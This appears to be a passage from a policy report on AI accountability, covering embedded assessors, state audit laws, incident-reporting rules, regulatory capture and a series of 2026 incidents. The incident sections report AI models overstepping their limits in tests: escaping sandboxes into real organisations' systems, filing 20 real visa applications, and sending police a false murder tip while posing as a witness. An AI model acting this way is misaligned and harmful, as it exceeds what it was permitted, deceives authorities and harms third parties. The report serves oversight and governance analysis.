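No developer funds CAISI, which supports its independence. But it can't serve as the independent check on a partnership it belongs to, and political leaders can decide what it publishes.

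### What the assessors have found

The most detailed result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

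Their main measurement was an index of benchmark results. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

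The main finding reached a wide public because AP (2026) reported it the same day, but most of the supporting evidence did not. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. METR had already started work in August, which may explain the difference. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list in general terms what it could and could not discuss.

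Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where they previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR had less to gain from a reassuring answer, but no outsider can repeat the analysis.

METR has also shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's sample, questions and framing were too weak to show much about the overall risk. An earlier METR (2026) review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work was more favourable and found the evidence generally clear.

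The embedded assessments at OpenAI have only just begun. Transluce can't finish before mid-January 2027, and Apollo will need until about March.

### The audits that Illinois will require

Embedded assessors work inside a company at its invitation. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, will require every large developer it covers to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the developer meets the law's safety framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work.

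The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat, but the law places some limits on this arrangement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes further rules on financial independence. These rules can keep out an auditor that owns shares in Larkfield, but they can't stop an auditor from hoping to be hired again next year.

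An audit also can't be more demanding than the framework it checks. If Larkfield promises "appropriate testing", the auditor can confirm little more than that some testing took place. If it promises to delay any release for as long as an expert can get past the filter in under 40 hours, the auditor can check the test record to see whether Larkfield kept its word. This is another reason for states to require precise answers in the frameworks.

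Opponents of the bill asked who would be qualified to act as an auditor. One said in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from doing it, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified the qualifications, but the trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards or certification. The bill's sponsor, Didech, told legislators that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, Capitol News Illinois reported. An accounting firm can check whether Larkfield followed its own procedure. It would have more trouble judging whether Larkfield's hacking tests were any good, so the states need to use the time before 2028 to set standards for judging such tests.

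### An outside check on the NSA's decisions

Under Executive Order 14409, the government itself makes claims that nobody outside it can check, including whether a model has passed the secret hacking threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order's ambiguous wording as letting the NSA director both set the threshold and make the final decision on whether a model meets it. It argues that no outside expert could then catch mistakes. If the NSA set the threshold too high, its own tests would keep showing that few models were dangerous.

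The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These research organisations work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. The article names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government approves cloud computing services in a similar way, with outside assessors testing a product before an agency authorises it.

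The proposal also covers the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early. The government has published no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, so that a company can tell whether it qualifies.

These centres would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would appoint the assessors and already gives them much of their work. A centre that told the NSA its threshold was wrong would be criticising part of its own sponsor. Congress could reduce this problem by having another department pay for the assessments and by requiring the centres to send their findings directly to the congressional intelligence committees. Even without these changes, a second group of experts with access to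 the secret standard would be better than none.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can involve a week with the public product or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company, including its computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions.

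Applied to Larkfield, the levels might support conclusions like these:

| Level | How the auditor works | What it might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies mostly on the company's information; the best existing practice in January 2026 | The filter that Larkfield supplied resisted the auditor's attacks |
| 2 | Sees more confidential information and considers the company as a whole | Larkfield tests and changes its filters in the way it claims |
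| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions on trust, across all relevant systems and processes | Larkfield's safety claims also hold for the models it uses only internally |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Larkfield is not hiding an unfiltered copy of the model |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond level 1, since METR's staff can question Anthropic's employees and compare private documents with public ones. But METR cannot rule out that a determined company would hide something from its staff.

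The proposal would also make conclusions expire. Once Larkfield rewrites its filter, a finding about the old one should lapse automatically until someone tests the new one. To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. A separate body would accredit auditors and could remove them. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

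Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from such a system. That is a reason to look closely at who would write the standards, but a reader still needs to know what an auditor was able to see.

### Time, secrecy and people

Access on this scale takes a lot of work. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks) to answer one main question about one company. Apollo's team of six will put in up to 24 person-months over its four-month pilot. Transluce's six weeks are longer than the 30 days the executive order allows for government testing.

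If such an assessment started only when a model was finished, it could delay every release by weeks. It makes more sense to keep assessors in place, so that they already know Larkfield's records, staff and earlier filters when a new version arrives. They can also catch problems that a final test would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose well before the end of development.

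The money may come from donors, companies or the state. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or twenty times CAISI's budget. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Its own standard is that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. That standard will be hard to meet if much of Anthropic's billion goes to Accenture, which also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

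Each new assessor also gives attackers another place to look for secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. Having assessors work on a developer's own premises and computers, as Transluce's staff will, reduces this risk but gives the developer more opportunity to watch what they do.

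Few people can do this work, and many of them come from the companies. Evaluators need to know how a test can go wrong as well as how to run it. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, who leads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations ignore basic matters such as how much a model's answers vary with the wording of a request. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has also stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Giving each of five developers a permanent team of six would take 30 experts. That seems achievable, but only if governments and assessors don't keep hiring the same people from each other.

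### Assessors who depend on the company's goodwill

Gyges (2026), a blunt critic of embedded assessors, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He also doubts METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would normally have to step aside from an audit.

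Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. People in the field reply that it has always been small, and that former employees are well suited to evaluating models.

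Friendship and dependence have not stopped METR from publishing criticism of Anthropic. They may still affect how strongly METR words a finding or which question it asks next, and outsiders could not tell. The effect would probably be strongest when a bad finding could cost Anthropic billions, and METR's published reviews of the company have mostly concluded that the current risks are low.

A partnership agreement could make assessors less dependent. It could require Larkfield to give 90 days' notice and public reasons before ending an assessor's access, and to accept a replacement. The assessor could send its full report to the government agency and Larkfield at the same time, so officials would still see any evidence redacted from the public version. The agency could also let the assessor check the agency's own test of the model. The assessor could then contradict either side, although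 only a law could force them to act on the result.

### When a clean report misleads

A weak audit can do harm if it makes people less careful. Suppose 100 developers have a filter like Larkfield's and 20 of the filters have a serious flaw. A good auditor finds 12 of the flaws, raises no false alarms, and issues 88 clean reports, of which 8 (9 percent) are wrong. If the auditor keeps quiet about half of the flaws it finds, for fear of losing access, 14 of 94 clean reports (15 percent) are wrong. A poor auditor that finds only 2 flaws issues 98 clean reports, of which 18 (18 percent) are wrong.

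The poor audit gives customers almost no new information, because they already knew that 20 percent of the filters were flawed. But its clean report looks the same as the good auditor's. If a hospital drops its own precautions after reading the poor audit's report, it is worse off than with no audit at all.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" for the most serious dangers. Companies do not yet make clear, standard claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. She would like the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue over it and develop better standards.

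Her objection is strongest when an auditor vouches for a company's safety as a whole, and much weaker when the claim is narrow. An assessor can already establish that Larkfield ran the tests it described, that its public summary matches its private data, or that the model it released is the one officials examined. METR's calculation of 1.97 was a check of this kind, and it didn't require anyone to settle how dangerous the models were. Until better methods exist, a regulator would do well to ask auditors for many such narrow answers, each stating which version was tested and what evidence was withheld, and to refuse any report that simply declares a model safe.

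## Reporting and acting on incidents

Testers and auditors try to find problems before anyone gets hurt, but in 2026 the tests themselves caused several. During tests, AI agents broke into companies' computers, filed visa applications and sent the police a false murder tip. The third question of the accountability test is what follows a failure, and incidents like these show the answer in practice.

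Suppose Larkfield's model escapes from a simulated network during a test and gets into a real hospital's payroll system. Someone then has to detect the break-in, tell the hospital and officials, investigate, repair the damage, inform the public and decide on a penalty. Different bodies have the power to compel different steps, and for some steps hardly anyone has that power.

| Step | Who can compel it in the United States | Who can compel it in the EU |
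|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hardly anyone, though California can enforce what a developer's own safety framework promises | The Commission, since developers must keep track of serious incidents |
| Notify those harmed | States, under data-breach laws, if personal data leaked | Data protection authorities, in similar cases |
| Notify officials | California's attorney general; New York's from January 2027 | The Commission |
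| Investigate | The FTC, police and prosecutors; a court, once a victim sues | The Commission, which can also test the model |
| Remedy | Courts, and the FTC in some cases | The Commission, which can order a fix or a withdrawal |
| Publish | Nobody as a rule, unless the incident matters to a listed company's investors | Nobody as a rule |
| Penalise | The attorneys general, with fairly small fines; courts under other laws | The Commission, with much larger fines |

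The most awkward gap is that reporting deadlines generally start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that seldom reads its logs has less to report than a careful one. The hospital is also in a weak position, because the state laws on frontier AI require Larkfield to inform officials, not the hospital. If the model copied employees' records, though, a data-breach law probably entitles those employees to a notice.

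### What counts as a reportable incident

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury,
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm,
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury,
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

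The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report can be short, with the date, a plain description and the reason the incident qualifies. The public can also file reports. New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition but allows only 72 hours.

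The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful models must report these incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, from two days for disrupted critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm.

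On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published a much broader definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. If a criminal hijacks the agent with a planted message, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they would not regard the agent as the primary cause. They also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

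| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | California's emergency office |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost the same | 72 hours | A New York state office |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
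| The three agencies' practices | Significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits | None that binds | NIST, the NSA and CISA |

Larkfield's hospital break-in would be a control incident under the agencies' practices, which define incidents most broadly but which no company has to follow. If nobody was hurt, it would probably not be reportable in California or New York. In Europe, whether it was reportable would depend on how badly it disrupted the hospital.

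The ten practices cover the whole response, from limiting what an agent can reach to checking that its confinement works before it starts again. They include drills, an inbox for reports from outsiders, and coordination with affected parties. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that they also include a root-cause analysis and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. But for now each company is to set its own criteria and severity scores, so two developers could grade the same break-in differently. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices are voluntary, so they would do little for a hospital if Larkfield had decided to ignore them.

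### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic was testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead, according to Hoefer. It filed 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

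| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The model submits one application |
| August | The model submits 19 more |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report, and the Super Intelligence Force responds |

Most of these dates come from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The day of discovery is missing. If "late September" means 21 to 30 September, Anthropic took between 8 and 17 days to tell the State Department. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it made the discovery on 23 September or later, and it would have missed a 72-hour deadline by at least five days.

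Probably neither law applied. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. SB 53 was in force, but the applications did not kill or injure anyone, and there is no sign of catastrophic harm. The fourth kind of incident does not fit either, because on the public facts the model misled the State Department, not Anthropic. The 20 forms, which nobody processed, also seem to fall short of the EU definition. Even if SB 53 had applied, telling the State Department would not have satisfied it, because reports must go to California's emergency office. That office keeps them confidential, so outsiders do not know whether Anthropic filed one anyway.

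The case resembles a control incident. The agencies' document, which came out a week after the disclosure, lists unauthorised communications with outside parties as an example. Somebody would still have to decide whether the communications in this case were "significant".

The longest delay came before any of these deadlines would have started. Between 113 and 152 days passed from the May application to its discovery, depending on the exact dates. If Anthropic had noticed that application in May and fixed the test, the model might never have sent the other 19. A duty to check the logs of every test that could reach the internet might have led to earlier discovery, which a faster reporting deadline would not have done.

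Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the behaviour without naming the organisations. Anthropic said the organisations had asked not to be named, and it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The public learned that the State Department was involved only through one of its officials, who gave Axios the number of applications and the months.

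### A demand that is "not optional"

The Super Intelligence Force described the same events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Its leaders told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected organisations, and to help anyone it had harmed. In the statement that Curi and colleagues published, they also said that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and put them right, and that this process "is not optional".

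The statement named no penalty, no deadline in days and no law that creates the duty. It mentioned the "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured from the leading developers, apparently the Accord, but that pledge is voluntary and not every developer signed it. The closest federal crimes, such as lying to the government or breaking into a computer, generally require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, so they fit poorly when a model does something that its developer neither ordered nor noticed.

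Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The demand may well work on a company that fears what the Force's leaders could do in their other jobs. But even a company that wanted to comply would have had to guess what counted as an incident and whom to call.

The Force began to fill in these details at its first official meeting on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the Force also commissioned a report from the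 president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability". If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end on 12 February 2027.

In November the Force discussed how to get victims of AI-powered attacks in critical industries to report them. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the law behind cyber threat information sharing was due to expire the following month. On 3 December the Force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the Accord's four main goals, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still called "nonbinding". According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and deal with control standards and board reviews in January. These auditors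 might eventually catch an incident that a company has missed or hidden, but the Force has so far announced no penalty for failing to report one.

### The other incidents of 2026

The visa applications were among the year's mildest incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they had used a previously unknown software flaw. According to PBS, OpenAI called the breach a "significant security incident".

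The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

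This first search missed a batch of records. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported no further cases as severe as the four. The visa applications are consistent with this result, since Anthropic considers them much less severe, but they suggest that a search for break-ins can overlook a model that fills in a public form, or rank it too low to report.

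On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed a July incident in one of its own tests, a week after its staff noticed it. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act put reporting duties on developers, so neither would require a government tester such as the Institute to report its own mistake.

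In July, an Anthropic model posed as someone who knew about an unsolved murder and sent Philadelphia police a false tip through a website. Anthropic detected the incident in late September and notified the department on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

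| Incident | Who disclosed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI, 21 July | An outside investigation and an FTC inquiry |
| Claude models get into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, 30 July | Pauses in testing and training, a METR investigation and an FTC inquiry |
| Agents act against real people in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | New limits on internet access and live monitoring |
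| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a fourth organisation | Anthropic, 9 September | The search of 481 million transcripts |
| A Claude model sends police a false murder tip | Anthropic to the police, 7 October | Public criticism and a meeting with the police |
| A Claude model files 20 visa applications | Anthropic to the State Department, 8 October | The Force's demand for immediate reports |

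The companies themselves took the most concrete remedial steps. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for a time and briefly paused its in-house ones and some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations in October. The pauses delayed work, so they were more than gestures, but Anthropic chose them and could decide when to end them. No authority is publicly known to have fined anyone over any of the six incidents, although the FTC's inquiry into agents that escaped their tests could still lead to action.

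### Is voluntary disclosure a success or a failure?

Supporters of partnership can fairly say that the public knows about most of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. The State Department had apparently not realised that a machine was behind the 20 forms. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then urged other developers to do the same. Under a harsher system, the companies' lawyers might have advised them not to look for incidents.

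But partnership was only one of several pressures on them. Hugging Face could have discovered the break-in itself. By October, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and hiding a known problem from investors could have led to lawsuits. The fourth break-in came to light because Anthropic was collecting records for an independent assessor. It is hard to say how open they would have been without these other pressures.

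The companies also controlled what the public heard. Anthropic decided what to search for, when to tell people and how serious the results were. "Minimal real-world impact" seems a fair description of some unprocessed visa forms, but less so of a false murder tip, which can waste detectives' time or turn their attention to an innocent person.

The absence of fines is not by itself a sign of failure, since the FAA also spares most pilots who promptly report an honest mistake. But that policy relies on pilots risking a penalty if they keep quiet. AI developers seldom face such a penalty, because most of the incidents of 2026 fall outside the American reporting laws. Without a fine, hiding a flaw often does a developer less harm than disclosing it. The company that reported 20 visa forms received a public warning from the White House, while a rival that had never searched its logs received only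 the same general instruction as everyone else.

The incidents are therefore decent evidence that developers will voluntarily report problems when the damage is small, but they also suggest that the partnership is poor at imposing consequences.

### Penalising silence

A better system would punish late or dishonest reporting more than the accident. Larkfield's partnership agreement could require it to search, within a week, the records of any test that might have had internet access. Larkfield would have 24 hours to tell the hospital about a break-in and 72 hours to send officials a first report, in which honest mistakes would be allowed. It would have to give a full account of the cause within 30 days, and an independent assessor would check that account against the logs.

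Suppose the government could also charge $1 million for each day beyond the 72 hours until the company reported the incident. A company that took between 8 and 17 days to report, as Anthropic did with the State Department, would owe between $5 million and $14 million. That would matter more to a frontier developer than a single $1 million fine. Officials could write such a charge into a government contract, but otherwise they would need a statute.

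Companies may write cautious reports with nothing useful in them. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what the engineers knew, is as valuable to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The government could promise not to fine a company for an accident on the basis of a prompt and truthful report. The promise should not cover a company that ignored a known flaw, and it should leave the hospital free to claim compensation.

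The same protection would make sense for near-misses. Hoefer notes that researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, want reporting systems to include them. If Larkfield's filter stops its model just before it reaches the hospital's network, there is no victim to complain and no damage to investigate, so only Larkfield knows that the test nearly went wrong. Other developers may be running the same test with the same mistake.

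## Recognising and preventing capture

A promise to forgive honest accidents requires an official to decide which accidents were honest. That official may be too lenient if they hope to work for Larkfield one day, or too harsh if their minister has quarrelled with the company. Industry capture occurs when companies steer an overseer away from the public interest, and political capture occurs when political leaders do. People in AI policy often accuse one another of capture but seldom explain what would prove it.

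### What capture is and what would prove it

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The state can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Airlines gained enough from this to pay for lobbyists, but each passenger lost too little to make organising worthwhile. Anyone who accepts this theory will be suspicious when a large AI developer asks for licensing.

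Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars diagnosed capture too easily. A rule that helps an industry may also help the public, and a bad rule may be an honest mistake. Carpenter therefore asks anyone alleging capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause it. Carpenter and Moss also point out that companies can use their influence to weaken rules as well as to keep out rivals, and that capture comes in degrees. A weakly captured agency still does more good than harm, so repairing it makes more sense than abolishing it.

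The law professor James Kwak studied a kind of capture that needs no bribe or threat. He argued that financial regulators before 2008 came to see the world as bankers did. People tend to side with those they look up to, know socially or see as part of their own group. This kind of capture is plausible in AI, where government testers and company engineers often studied in the same departments and go to the same conferences. It is also very hard to prove, because the official sincerely believes the industry's view and the industry may never have planned to influence them.

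Elected leaders are supposed to set an agency's priorities, so a president can legitimately tell CAISI to test for cyber risks before biological ones. It would be political capture, however, for a president to have CAISI soften a finding to help a donor or exaggerate one to hurt a critic.

Agreement between an agency and a company does not show whether the agency has been captured. Suppose government testers recommend that a developer delay a release, then drop the recommendation a week later. Outsiders could not tell which of several very different explanations was correct.

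| | Why the officials changed their minds | What their records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement | Larkfield repaired the filter | A successful retest, dated before the decision |
| Industry capture | Larkfield hinted that it might not submit its next model | The same test results, and a milder conclusion after a call from the company |
| Political capture | A minister wanted good news before a summit | The same test results, and a milder conclusion after a call from the minister's office |

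Outsiders could also look for favouritism by comparing an agency's decisions across companies, but there are few decisions to compare. Suppose an agency has reviewed 20 models, ten of them from companies on good terms with the government. It objected to one of these and four of the others. Even if the agency ignored politics, a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time. Outsiders would need to compare many more releases, or see the agency's records, to tell favouritism from chance.

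### What 17 interviews found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the best-known interview study of capture in American AI policy, draws on only 17 interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held the interviews, which were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five people from universities and research organisations, six from American civil society, three from the European Union and one from Britain. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence, could add others, and chose those they thought mattered most.

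| Channel | Interviews that identified it | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby at private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Steer research through money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts, or release only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' admiration for executives and engineers |
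| Media capture | 7 | Pay for content and build ties with journalists |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. The interviewees' worries therefore fit Carpenter and Moss's account better than Stigler's.

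The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it changed a policy. The list may have prompted some answers, the sample was not random, and none of the interviewees represented the companies. No rules for general-purpose AI were in force at the time, so the interviewees had no enforcement to judge. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation and agreed on little beyond preventing harm, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. This makes it difficult to meet Carpenter's first requirement, which is to state what the public interest is.

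Lobbying is easier to measure. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. Political spending has grown since. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group on the other side. These sums are good evidence that companies want influence, but they don't show how much influence the companies gained, and these donors had opposing aims.

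Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more pessimistic than most of the 2024 interviewees and see the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly defends the companies, arguing that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It also warns that a central AI regulator would attract many other interest groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, because AI threatens their business. An agency that resists the developers could still give in to one of these groups.

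### How a testing partnership invites capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI has all three, and a voluntary testing partnership adds some further weaknesses.

CAISI needs developers' cooperation to test their next models as well as their current ones. If CAISI publicly criticised Larkfield, Larkfield could deliver its next model late or leave out the helpful-only version. Larkfield need not threaten anyone, because the testers can foresee the risk. They may then write "residual weakness" where they would otherwise have written "failure", and a reader could not distinguish this from ordinary scientific caution. CAISI has agreements with five large developers, so losing even one would greatly reduce what it can examine.

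People also move between the agency and the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he led the institute's safety work, and he is now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. There is no public evidence that either favoured a company while in government. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024. One expected them to become as common as in the defence industry once a company's fortunes depended on how an agency interpreted a single line of law.

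Relying on companies' expertise can narrow the questions officials ask. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. If Larkfield designs a hacking test and explains how to score it, officials may spend a month debating whether the model scored 70 or 75 percent without asking whether the test measures anything dangerous.

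Finally, the government is supposed to oversee American AI companies while also promoting them and buying their models. CAISI's duties include both testing American models and defending their makers against foreign rules. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors, and critics complained that it put promotion first. In 1974 Congress split the commission in two and gave licensing to a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the government has not separated promotion from oversight in AI.

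### CAISI in 2026

CAISI is the obvious place to look for capture, because it has little money, has had trouble keeping a director and has moved closer to the White House.

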